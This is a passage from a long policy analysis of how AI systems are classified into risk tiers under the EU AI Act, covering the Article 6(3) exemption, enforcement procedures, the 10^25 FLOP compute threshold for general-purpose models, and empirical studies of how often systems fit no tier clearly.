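The order of the questions matters because the Article 6(3) exemption is not available for products under Annex I. A rater who asked question 6 before question 4 could wrongly exempt one of these products. Question 3 separates two kinds of exception. In Gasiola's view, emotion recognition at work for medical reasons is still very risky, but its benefits justify it. Crime prediction that doesn't rely solely on profiling or personality traits is outside the ban, and may or may not be high-risk.

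His example is a system that decides which applicants a university admits. The answers to questions 1 and 4 are no and the answer to question 5 is yes, which leaves only question 6. Two raters who disagree about such a system can see which question they disagree on. If they had only the final labels, they might argue at length about fundamental rights before noticing that one of them had missed a line in Annex III.

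But a question with two possible answers can still be hard to answer. Gasiola admits that the terms in Article 5 have an "open texture", and that whether a system manipulates people harmfully may need a decision case by case. He and the Commission also differ on two of the six questions:

| Question | Gasiola | Commission's draft |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Emotion recognition at work for medical or safety reasons | High-risk, with no further assessment | High-risk, unless the provider can use the Article 6(3) exemption |
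| 6. Significant risk | The provider assesses the actual risk, and the conditions in Article 6(3) are examples | The four conditions are a complete list, with no separate assessment of risk |

These experts are reading the same law, and their disagreement over question 6 could affect the tier of many systems. Gasiola published his diagram nine months before the draft guidelines appeared, though, and if he now accepted the Commission's reading, that would count in favour of guidelines. Only experiments can show whether a chain of questions makes ordinary raters agree more.

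### Guidelines that nobody has to follow

Although the Commission's guidelines are not binding, in practice they limit providers' freedom to read Article 6 in their own way. Under Article 80 of the Act, in the 2024 text, national authorities are to use the guidelines when they check whether a provider was entitled to the exemption. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard also expects national authorities to follow them, and Secure Privacy advises companies that depart from them to keep a file explaining why.

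So the guidelines could produce considerable agreement without being legally binding. The greater danger is that everyone follows them and the Court of Justice later interprets Article 6 differently, in which case thousands of classifications could be wrong even though raters agreed on them.

The guidelines also came three and a half months after the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the Commission official Renate Nikolay signalled a possible delay a week before the deadline and said that the guidance needed to provide legal certainty. Under the original timetable, providers would have had only a draft for the ten or eleven weeks before the high-risk rules applied.

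datalawgy replies that the postponement of the rules may make up for the delay. This is true for providers who are willing to plan around a draft, since the rules for Annex III now start more than eighteen months after its publication. Those who wait for the final version may have much less time. If the Commission takes until August 2027, they will have four months.

### Deciding who decides

Supporters of a formal procedure doubt that any text can settle every case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this problem with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but people can argue about roller skates, and a longer list of examples won't end the arguments because people will invent new devices that the list doesn't cover. The program that suggests a forklift permit is a borderline case like the roller skates.

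The history of the Article 6(3) exemption supports this view. Gasiola recounts that the Commission's 2021 proposal classified every system that matched a use in Annex III as high-risk, so raters would only have had to compare the product with the list. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, wanted the classification to take account of a system's actual risk, and the exemption came out of the negotiations.

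The simpler rule would probably have produced more agreement, but it would also have put a program that finds a free hour for a job interview in the same tier as one that decides who gets an interview. To avoid such over-classification, lawmakers accepted a rule that requires more judgement. Some of the disagreement about Article 6(3) therefore results from a deliberate choice, and better drafting can't remove that disagreement without over-classifying programs like the scheduler.

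If judgement is unavoidable, the law can specify who decides, how long they may take and where the losing side can appeal. A borderline system then has one legal tier, even if experts still disagree about it. The decision may be wrong, but the provider, its customers and the inspectors know which duties apply.

### Article 80, sandboxes and the Court

Article 80 is the AI Act's own procedure for disputed exemptions. The 2024 text has these steps:

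1. A national market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to think an exempted system is really high-risk evaluates its classification.
2. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to meet the high-risk requirements and may set a deadline.
3. If people use the system in other countries too, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states.
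4. If the provider does not comply in time, it faces a fine, and the authority can restrict the system or ban it from the national market.
5. Other national authorities then have three months to object to the restriction. If one of them objects, or if the Commission believes the restriction breaks EU law, the Commission decides within six months of being notified whether it was justified.

Article 80 is more lenient toward honest mistakes than toward evasion. A provider who misjudged a borderline case and corrects it in time faces no fine under this article.

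Under this procedure, an authority can move a system up to high-risk, but nobody reviews systems that providers over-classified out of caution. Over time, this could make classifications across the market stricter without making them more accurate.

Article 80 also covers only providers who claimed the exemption. If the provider of the job-description program decides that its product is outside Annex III altogether, the product never appears in the public register. Inspectors are then less likely to notice it, and they would have to rely on their more general powers to challenge the classification.

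A company that wants an authority's opinion before selling an AI system can apply to a regulatory sandbox, a programme for developing and testing systems under official supervision. Each member state must have at least one operating by 2 August 2027, according to FPF. The July amendment also allows the Commission's AI Office to run one at EU level for the systems it supervises. Smaller companies get priority there, including "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees.

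A sandbox is a good place to discuss the forklift suggestion because the authority can see how recruiters respond to it. However, capacity is limited, and the discussion helps other companies only if the authority publishes its conclusions.

The Court of Justice can settle an interpretation for the whole EU, but it has to wait for a case. Typically, a provider would challenge an authority's order before a national court, and the national judge would ask the Court what Article 6 means. The Court usually takes more than a year to answer. Since the rules for Annex III do not apply until December 2027, a first judgment on the exemption is unlikely before 2029.

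### Medical devices and South Korea

EU medical device regulators have dealt with borderline products for decades. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sorts devices into four main classes by risk, and for most devices above the lowest class, an independent body has to examine the manufacturer's work before the product goes on sale. A second rater therefore sees the classification early. If the manufacturer and that body disagree on the class, the national authority in the manufacturer's country decides.

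A member state can also ask the Commission to decide a product's class, or whether it is a medical device. The Commission consults a group of national experts and then issues a decision that applies throughout the EU. In 2017 it used a similar power under the previous law to decide that cranberry products for preventing or treating cystitis are not medical devices.

Most questions never reach that stage. National authorities discuss difficult products with each other and publish the answers they agree on in a manual. Like the AI guidelines, the manual is not binding, but its entries come from products that authorities had to deal with, whereas the Commission wrote its AI examples before anyone had to apply Article 6.

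Even so, authorities have classified the same product differently. Finnish regulators treated vaginal capsules containing live bacteria as a medicine, although the manufacturer sold them as a medical device. In the *Laboratoires Lyocentre* case of 2013, the Court of Justice held that one country could treat a product as a medicine even if another treated it as a device. The 2017 regulation has since allowed the Commission to take up such questions on its own initiative, but does not require it to.

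South Korea gives companies a more direct way to resolve doubts about classification. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems in listed areas such as health care, energy, hiring and lending that can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. A company must check in advance whether its system is high-impact. If it is unsure, it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT, which may consult an expert committee. The implementing rules give the ministry about a month to reply, with one possible extension.

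| | AI Act, Article 80 | EU medical devices | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | A national authority | The manufacturer or the independent body, a member state, or the Commission | The company |
| Usual timing | After the system is on the market | Before sale for disputes with the independent body, otherwise at any time | Before the company offers the system |
| Who decides | The national authority, and the Commission if an objection follows | A national authority, or the Commission for the whole EU | The ministry |
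| Possible results | Exempt or high-risk | Any class, or not a medical device | High-impact or not |

The South Korean procedure would be the most useful to the maker of the job-description program, because the company could get an official answer about its product before launch. The AI Act gives providers no comparable right. An EU company outside a sandbox has to classify its system, start selling and wait to see whether an inspector objects.

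South Korea also avoids differences between national regulators, because a single ministry answers companies' requests. This makes the answers more consistent, although the ministry can repeat the same mistake across many requests. It is too early to know how many companies will use the procedure, or whether the ministry can meet its deadline if thousands do.

### Slow and uneven procedures

A procedure needs someone to carry it out. The EU's 27 member states had to designate their market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025. Almost a year later, FPF found that only a limited number had told the Commission which office would serve as their single point of contact. It names Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, plus Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, whose national decisions were not yet final.

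Even with every office in place, some disputes will start slowly. If a national authority wants the AI Office to act on a system that only the AI Office supervises, the European Union gives the AI Office up to four months to say whether it will.

The other worry is that national authorities will reach different answers. The European Commission says a high-risk classification has the same effect in every member state, but the authorities that check classifications have different budgets, staff and habits. One country may question every claimed exemption while another questions almost none. Article 80 might not reveal the difference, because if an authority never opens a case, there is no decision for anyone to object to.

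Defenders of the procedure can answer that the EU has already moved part of the work to a single office. Under the July amendment, the AI Office also supervises AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines, so one rater replaces 27 for some of the most widely used products. For other products, authorities must report their findings to each other, which should bring the most serious disagreements to the Commission.

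Slow decisions are also less of a problem if each one settles many later cases. Every maker of recruitment software could use a published ruling on the forklift suggestion to classify similar features, and the Commission could add the ruling to the next version of its guidelines. The medical-device manual grows in roughly this way. But Article 80 does not require authorities to publish their reasoning. If they report it only to each other, the next provider with the same feature will still have to guess how to classify it.

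## Replacing judgement with numeric thresholds or with duties that need no tier

Even with clearer guidelines and formal procedures, someone still has to judge what an AI system does to people. Some researchers and lawmakers would rather base duties on a quantity that anyone can check, as the AI Act already does for the most powerful general-purpose models. Others would rely less on categories and base a company's duties on the harm its particular system is likely to cause, or on the rights of the people it affects.

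### The computing-power threshold

The AI Act has a separate tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This is roughly the risk of serious harm to health, security, rights or society that can spread through the products built on a model. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model belongs in the tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

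Raters could argue for a long time about which models those are, so the law adds a numeric threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ (ten million billion billion) floating-point operations, unless its provider shows otherwise. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers.

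*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for such thresholds because computation is an objective quantity, developers of frontier models can't do without it, and regulators can act on it early. The European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), expects providers to estimate a model's training computation before the main training run starts. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will. Tests for dangerous abilities can't be run that early, because there is no trained model to test yet.

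The Commission uses a lower threshold, $10^{23}$ training operations, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. It chose this figure after looking at eight models with roughly one billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), which took between 0.75 and 6.5 × $10^{23}$ operations to train. This threshold is only an indication, so a model that took $10^{24}$ operations to train is still not general-purpose if all it does well is transcribe speech.

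### Estimating training computation

Providers can estimate the total from their hardware or from the design of the model. The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

$N$ is the number of chips, $L$ the training time in seconds, $H$ each chip's peak speed in operations per second and $U$ the average share of that speed the chips reach. At 40% of a peak speed of $10^{15}$ operations per second, 10,000 chips cross the threshold after 29 days.

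For many large language models, the other method is even simpler:

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

$P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × $10^{24}$, just under the threshold.

The provider then adds the computation used for other work that improved the model, such as fine-tuning. If the provider generated 100 private training examples and kept the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Safety tests and failed experiments don't count.

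The European Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Raters who stay within that margin can put a model on different sides of the $10^{25}$ threshold only if the true figure is between 0.7 and 1.3 × $10^{25}$. If models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10^{23}$ to $10^{27}$, only about 7% of them would be in that range.

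Unusual designs can cause larger differences. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 has 671 billion parameters, uses only 37 billion for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

| Estimate for DeepSeek-V3 | Operations | Side of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Design method, 37 billion parameters | 3.3 × $10^{24}$ | Below |
| Design method, 671 billion parameters | 6.0 × $10^{25}$ | Above |
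| Hardware method, at 50% of peak speed | 5.0 × $10^{24}$ | Below |

The second estimate is wrong because the Commission offers the formula only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every input. The mistake is easy to make, and it changes the tier. The hardware estimate uses DeepSeek's reported 2.788 million chip-hours and the utilisation rate that the Commission assumes in its own examples. It is about 50% higher than the first estimate but gives the same tier.

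In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem with complex designs and the need for standard methods. They also discuss ways to verify the figures, such as comparing the two methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. Regulators now rely on what developers report about themselves (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). In practice, then, only people with access to a developer's records can check the figures.

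### Contesting the label

A provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission assesses whether its arguments "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question. The provider cannot rely on safeguards as an argument, since a model with safeguards still has risks that the provider must keep managing. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

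So the threshold settles the easy cases, but contested ones still require judgement. The Commission also expects the level of the "most advanced models" to rise, so a provider whose model took 2 × $10^{25}$ operations to train has a stronger argument in 2026 than in 2024 that its model falls below that level.

Lawyers also disagree about what the tier requires. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model belongs in the tier only if it has high-impact capabilities and also meets the Act's separate definition of systemic risk. The European Commission puts a model in the tier as soon as it has those capabilities and leaves the provider to prove that the risk is absent.

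### A reliable number and a poor measure of danger

Two assessors with the same records would nearly always agree on whether a training run passed $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. That makes the threshold reliable, but it is a valid measure of risk only if models above it are more dangerous than models below it. The Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

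Training computation has become a less accurate proxy for general ability since 2024. Meta reported using 3.8 × $10^{25}$ operations, nearly four times the EU's threshold, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. Five months later, DeepSeek reported that the base version of V3, which fell below the threshold, beat the base version of Meta's model on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the training computation. These benchmarks measured general ability, which the threshold is supposed to track, rather than danger.

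Developers have also moved some of the computation from training to use. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was an early model that reasoned at length before answering and did better when it had more time. The reinforcement learning that teaches a model to do this counts toward the threshold, but the computation the model uses for each answer doesn't. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that needs $10^{26}$ training operations in a model that answers in one pass may need only $10^{24}$ in one that samples and reasons repeatedly. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but even a much smaller reduction could bring a model below the threshold.

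Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, weakens the link further because the small model acquires some of the large one's ability. The small model's provider doesn't have to count the operations used to train the large model, though it must count those used to generate the answers if the data aren't public.

A compute threshold can miss specialised models, which can be dangerous in one field without being large. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concerns a protein-design model trained with about $10^{24}$ operations, a tenth of the threshold. Article 51 allows the Commission to designate such a model as posing systemic risk anyway, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Designation covers this gap, but it depends on the kind of expert judgement that the threshold was meant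 to replace.

### Whether the EU has revised the threshold

Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The July 2026 amendment left the figure at $10^{25}$, and the Commission appears not to have changed it since.

The European Commission has known about the problem for some time. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February 2026 that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. The same note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which matter most for models below the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models would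 probably cross the threshold in the following months. The Commission's questions and answers on the threshold said that a handful of companies would be in the tier.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation to raise the threshold to $10^{26}$ and review it periodically, and notes that the Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically. Erben and colleagues also propose regular reviews. The United States used $10^{26}$ for a reporting duty until it revoked the executive order that imposed it.

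A higher threshold would exclude models like Llama 3.1 405B, which no longer belong in a tier for the most advanced models. It would still leave out V3 and ESM3, which would fall even further below it. Moving a single threshold can reduce either over-classification or under-classification, but it usually increases the other.

### Kaplow on rules and standards

The legal economist Louis Kaplow analysed this kind of choice in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Under a rule, lawmakers decide once, before anyone drives, which speeds are too fast, whereas under a standard drivers have to guess and a court decides afterwards.

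Rules therefore take more work to write than standards but less to apply. For Kaplow, the choice between them depends largely on how often a situation comes up. Lawmakers have good reason to work out a speed limit in advance if millions of people drive on the same roads, but they can leave the decision to a court when a situation is rare and every case is different.

By this reasoning, the AI Act uses numeric thresholds and judgement partly in the wrong places. It applies a threshold to the few dozen models near the frontier, which the Commission could examine one at a time, but relies on a judgement of whether a system "materially influences" a decision for the far more numerous products that sort job applicants or plan shifts.

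Kaplow also stresses a good argument for the threshold, which is that people can obey a rule more easily because they know its content before they act. The European Commission estimates the cost of a training run at the threshold in the tens of millions, so a developer has good reason to want to know its duties before it starts. Setting the threshold at $10^{25}$ also took little effort, though choosing a number that fits well would have taken more.

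The 55-mile limit is too low for an empty road at noon and too high for an icy one at night. Kaplow attributes this to the rule's simplicity, since lawmakers could set different limits for ice, darkness and traffic. The Commission could likewise combine training computation with benchmark scores and computation during use. Such a threshold would probably track danger better, but raters would then have to agree on which benchmarks to run and how.

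### Staying just below the line

When a threshold is published, developers know exactly how to avoid it. A company could stop training at 9 × $10^{24}$ operations, or train a large model for its own use and sell a model distilled from it. It could also build on someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the original took 3 × $10^{25}$ operations, another company could add almost $10^{25}$ without taking on those duties.

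There is little evidence on how many companies do this. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, interviewed companies and civil-society groups and held a workshop with 15 participants. They identified "positioning to minimize regulatory exposure" as a theme, but it concerned the AI Act as a whole, and 15 interviews can't show how common this is. No developer is publicly known to have cut a training run short to stay under $10^{25}$ FLOP. However, most developers keep their compute figures secret, so outsiders would not notice a cluster of models just below the threshold.

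Defenders of the threshold can answer that a developer that stops training early to stay below it usually gets a weaker model, and that the Commission can designate the model if it turns out to be strong anyway. The broad definition of training computation also stops developers from splitting one training run into several stages and counting only the last, which would be the simplest way to avoid the threshold. The objection about distillation is harder to answer, because the exclusion is in the Commission's own guidelines. The Commission says that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves.

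### Scaling duties to likely harm

Of the shift planners described earlier, the one that uses punctuality scores to set hours at a bakery with four employees is high-risk. The supermarket chain's planner, which uses customer flow to set the hours of 40,000 employees, probably isn't, although far more people could lose their income if it had a fault.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who argues that the AI Act's risk categories are predefined and inflexible and that providers largely certify themselves. Several people Hacker and colleagues consulted also doubted that fixed categories can work when so many harms depend on context.

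In 2024, Claudio Novelli and colleagues proposed that raters start from concrete scenarios rather than from the field in which a company uses a system. For each scenario, raters would assess the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable those people are and what could reduce the harm, then weigh the result against the interests that the system serves. For the shift planners, the number of employees and their dependence on variable pay would matter more than whether the software uses punctuality data.

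Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), would keep the four tiers but adjust the duties within them to the severity and uncertainty of the risk. The bakery would still have to follow the high-risk rules, but its data checks and human oversight could be simpler than those of a bank that scores borrowers. This proposal is easier to adopt because the Act already asks providers to reduce risk to an "acceptable" level. But it doesn't change the boundary between tiers, so it doesn't help raters who disagree about where that boundary lies.

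All of these schemes need a definition of acceptable risk. *Bounding the Black Box* finds that no major framework has defined it in measurable terms, and proposes a statistical method of certification. This method suits some harms. If a regulator decided that a medical chatbot may give dangerous advice in at most one conversation in 1,000, about 3,000 test conversations without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the chatbot meets this limit, provided the tests resemble real use. Teichmann notes that the Act sets no numeric limits for harms such as bias or intrusion into privacy, and setting them is partly a political and ethical decision.

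### Duties based on people's rights

Many civil-society groups distrust risk assessment for a different reason. The digital rights organisation Access Now argued in 2021 that the EU should base its AI regulation on rights rather than risks. On this view, a worker's right not to face discrimination doesn't depend on how likely discrimination is, and a company shouldn't be able to weigh that right against the benefits of its product.

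The Article 6(3) exemption sharpened these objections. In September 2023, while the Act was under negotiation, more than 100 organisations, including Access Now and European Digital Rights, asked lawmakers to remove it. They objected that the company subject to the law would decide whether the heaviest duties applied. Careless or dishonest providers gain the most from such a rule because they avoid compliance costs that their careful competitors pay. Civil-society participants in the study by Hacker and colleagues also called on the EU to close loopholes.

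Providers can reply that someone has to make the initial assessment. They can add that dishonest exemptions are riskier because of review by national authorities and the duty to register, which Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) confirms. These checks help less with honest mistakes, because outsiders can't see the provider's reasoning.

EU data protection law includes a duty that does not depend on a risk tier. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people have a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An employee can rely on this right whether or not the provider of her employer's shift-planning software classified it as high-risk. By contrast, the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act covers only decisions based on high-risk systems listed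 in Annex III. If the provider wrongly chose the lower tier, the employee may have to dispute the classification before she can get an explanation.

But "solely" and "similarly significant" also need interpretation, even though they involve no risk tier. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, a German credit agency argued that it only produced a score and that the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it, a question on which lawyers had disagreed for years.

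### Disagreement inside the assessment

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A case-by-case assessment would rely more on these terms, and Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) show in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that each has several reasonable meanings.

The probability of harm depends on how much use of a system raters count. Suppose a shift-planning system wrongly deprives someone of a week's work in one rota out of 10,000. For a single rota, the probability of harm is 0.01%. If 1,000 shops use the system every week for a year, the probability of at least one such error is over 99%.

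Raters also have to decide how to estimate the probability of an error that hasn't been observed yet. If a provider checks 1,000 rotas and finds no such error, one rater may estimate the probability at zero. Another, who starts by assuming that every error rate is equally likely, gets about 0.1%. A third, more cautious rater uses the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, about 0.3%. If regulators accept zero, a provider does best by collecting little data, which Gasiola and colleagues give as an example of "risk hacking". If regulators require the upper end, a provider that checks only 100 rotas has to report 3%, so it has a reason to test more.

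Severity is even harder to quantify, because harm to many rights has no natural unit. An EU court once awarded an individual €400 for an unlawful transfer of personal data, but there is no comparable figure for damage to democracy. Gasiola and colleagues recommend ranking harms by how seriously they interfere with rights, without assigning them monetary values.

The two parts then have to be combined. In this invented example, severity runs from 0 to 100:

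| | Rare but grave harm | Common but mild harm |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 90 | 5 |
| Probability | 1% | 50% |
| Severity × probability | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| High-risk if the product exceeds 2 | No | Yes |
| High-risk if severity exceeds 50, unless harm is almost impossible | Yes | No |

Two raters who agree on every number could still give the systems opposite labels. Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies the approach in the last row, which starts with severity, combined with weighing the system's benefits and the costs of regulation. They base this partly on the bans in Article 5, some of which apply however unlikely the harm is. Their analysis is legal and mathematical, so it shows how raters could disagree but not how often they would.

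Regulators could fix the method in advance by prescribing the event, the treatment of missing data and the formula, so that raters would differ only about the facts. That would turn much of the assessment back into a rule, which Kaplow's critics of simple rules would expect to fit poorly. Gasiola and colleagues suggest asking for estimates under several interpretations instead, which would at least show when a system's label depends on the choice of method.

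The other reply is that disagreement matters less when duties increase gradually. If the high-risk tier starts at 50 and two raters score a planner at 49 and 51, its provider has almost no duties under the first score and the full set under the second. On a sliding scale, the two scores would lead to nearly the same duties. But every provider would then gain a little from each point it took off its score, whereas under a fixed threshold, mainly those near it have a reason to lower theirs.

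## How often a company's AI system fits no tier clearly

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. It needed a figure to calculate the law's total cost to companies, but lawmakers had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses. The Commission reasoned that a tier meant for exceptional circumstances would not cover a larger share, rather than classifying applications to get the figure.

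Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, objected to the cost estimate in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022). The study behind the estimate assumed that 10% of AI systems were high-risk, and Voss quotes its statement that "the actual proportion is unknown". He adds that the sectors with high-risk uses produce up to 35% of Europe's economic output. That figure is weak evidence of the number of high-risk systems, because much of the software in a bank or a school matches no listed use. But he was right that the Commission had assumed the share rather than measuring it.

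The estimate also did not account for systems whose tier is unclear. Regulators can settle a few such cases one at a time, but if there are many, a lot of companies will have to guess their tier. If the cause is an unclear rule, lawmakers can fix it, but if raters lack facts about the product, only the provider can supply them.

### A count of 106 business systems

appliedAI, a Munich-based initiative that promotes the use of AI in companies, published an early count in March 2023. For *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), it took 106 systems from a public library of examples that it had built itself. The systems came from ten business functions, such as purchasing, marketing and human resources. Each entry described a company's problem and the AI system it used to solve it, usually in a few paragraphs drawn from public sources.

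appliedAI classified the systems with four questions that it had worked out with partner companies and that follow the Act's order, from scope through prohibited practices to high risk. It mainly applied the Commission's first draft of April 2021 and noted where later drafts differed. Lawyers and experts from the EU institutions checked the work. The published results give one label per system, with no separate ratings by different people.

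| Business function | High-risk | Unclear | Low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Accounting and finance | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Logistics and supply chain | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Marketing and sales | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| All ten functions | 19 (18%) | 42 (40%) | 44 (42%) |

The remaining system, which used facial recognition at an airport, was possibly prohibited. The high-risk share could be from 18% to 58%, depending on how the unclear cases are classified.

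The true share of high-risk systems is probably closer to 18%. In discussions with appliedAI, the EU institutions indicated that most of the unclear systems could be low-risk. But appliedAI expected companies to choose the high-risk tier when in doubt, so many more companies could prepare for the high-risk duties than have to.

### Trucks, call centres and fraud detection

Four parts of the draft caused 35 of the 42 unclear cases. Law enforcement accounted for 13, product safety for 12, critical infrastructure for five, and employment for five.

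One of the infrastructure cases is a system that the gas company Linde developed to warn its truck drivers of danger. It learned from weather, road and traffic data and police reports on two million accidents. The draft covered safety components "in the management and operation of road traffic". If the system fails, a driver may miss a warning, so the system sounds like a safety component. But Linde manages its own trucks, not the roads, and appliedAI left the case open.

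In employment, the Swiss telecoms company Swisscom uses AI to route each incoming call to the best-suited employee. appliedAI could not tell whether this counts as allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits. It had the same doubt about a chatbot from the food brand Maggi that suggests recipes based on the user's preferences. The doubt about the chatbot is less convincing, because the provision is about people at work and the chatbot is mainly for customers. A less cautious rater would have called the chatbot low-risk, so the 40% partly reflects how much doubt appliedAI needed before it marked a case unclear.

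The classification of law enforcement cases often depended on the phrase "on their behalf". The draft covered certain systems that the police and similar authorities use, or that others use on their behalf. Banks have a legal duty to look for money laundering, but it is unclear whether a bank that does so acts on behalf of the authorities. appliedAI marked one fraud detection system unclear for this reason. Yet it classified another, which flags suspicious transactions at Danske Bank, as high-risk because its purpose is to assess whether someone has committed a crime, and didn't raise the question of whose behalf the bank acts on. The two systems do much the same job, so even a single team can apply the label "unclear" inconsistently.

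For product safety, it was often difficult to decide where the product ends. For example, one system uses software to check passing freight trains for damage in photographs taken by cameras beside the railway. The software is not part of the train, but if it misses damage, an accident could follow.

Lawmakers have since removed some of these doubts. The final Act uses a European definition of critical infrastructure, where appliedAI had been unsure whether to use the European or the German one. Under its recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components of critical infrastructure, which helps classify several of the security tools in the sample.

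### Unclear law and missing facts

One way to tell the two causes apart is to imagine a rater who knows everything about the product. That rater would still be unsure about the bank, because no detail of the software shows what "on their behalf" means. They would also be unsure about a truck-warning system until someone decides how far "management of road traffic" extends.

The Commission's 2026 guidelines largely answer the legal question about Swisscom's call routing, but the case description lacks a fact the rater needs. The guidelines distinguish neutral criteria from personal behaviour, so routing calls by language would fall outside the employment provision, and routing them by each employee's past results would probably fall within it. The description mentions employees' knowledge and performance but doesn't explain what the software measures.

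appliedAI acknowledges that thin descriptions caused some of its unclear cases, but it did not count them. A better source on this point is Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*. They used an online map of AI projects in Germany to which companies and researchers submit their own entries. The map had 760 entries when they obtained the data. They first discarded 151, many of which had no description, named no product or were too vague to assess. Two computer scientists and a legal scholar then classified the other 609 separately under the first draft of the Act, in batches of about 50, and met after each batch to discuss their differences.

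| Result after discussion | Entries |
|---|---|
| Classified | 514 |
| Description too thin to classify | 70 |
| Law too unclear to classify | 21 |
| Duplicates | 4 |

Without the duplicates, 15% of these entries fitted no tier clearly, and missing facts were the reason more than three times as often as unclear law. Some of the 21 entries attributed to unclear law also lacked facts. Four of them concerned energy systems whose descriptions did not show whether a failure could threaten the power supply. Another was a program that detects adults who try to groom children in online chats. It might be high-risk if a judicial authority used it, but the entry didn't specify the user.

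The more plainly legal doubts concerned the terms "interaction" and "safety component". For example, one system draws maps of sea ice that help ships navigate, and the raters could not tell whether a safety component has to be built into the ship. appliedAI, working with a different sample, had the same problem with the railway cameras, which is good evidence that the wording was at fault. The EU narrowed the definition of "safety component" in July 2026.

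Hauer and colleagues also found a third cause, which is what the rater happens to know. At least one of them marked "not sure" for 139 of the 514 systems they eventually classified, or 27%, but all three did so for only three systems. The computer scientists had trouble with the draft's many references to other laws, and the legal scholar with specialised technology. Discussion resolved all of these cases. A small company that has an engineer but no lawyer would probably find many more systems unclear than the team did. (Before any discussion, all three raters chose the same label for 60.5% of the 514 systems, which is a measure of agreement and not of clarity.)

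Of the 514 systems, 160 were high-risk, or 31%. According to the paper's summary, the Act would regulate about 30% of systems, but another 39 had transparency duties only, which brings the regulated share to 39%. The high-risk share depends heavily on the sample. Medical devices made up 98 of the 160, and without them the share would be 15%, the top of the Commission's range. Only 25 systems, or 5%, were high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III.

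### One database, two levels of doubt

appliedAI has a non-profit subsidiary, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, which combined both sets of labels in a free public database. According to the slides for appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), it contains 641 systems, and about one in ten is unclear. This average hides a large gap, because 42 of appliedAI's 106 systems are unclear but only 21 of the other 535, or 4%.

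Part of the gap arises because Hauer and colleagues removed entries with thin descriptions, while appliedAI kept such cases and marked them unclear. Adding the 70 removed entries back raises Hauer and colleagues' share of unclear cases from 4% to 15%. The rest of the gap may come from the different products, from the discussions among raters with different training, or from appliedAI's readiness to call a case unclear.

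The appliedAI Institute for Europe offers the database to companies as a reference for classifying similar products, and to authorities as a way to align with providers. If enough people copied its labels, their classifications would agree more often. But the labels date from before April 2023, when the Act did not yet have the Article 6(3) exemption in its present form, so a company that copies a "high-risk" label might take on duties that the final law doesn't require of it.

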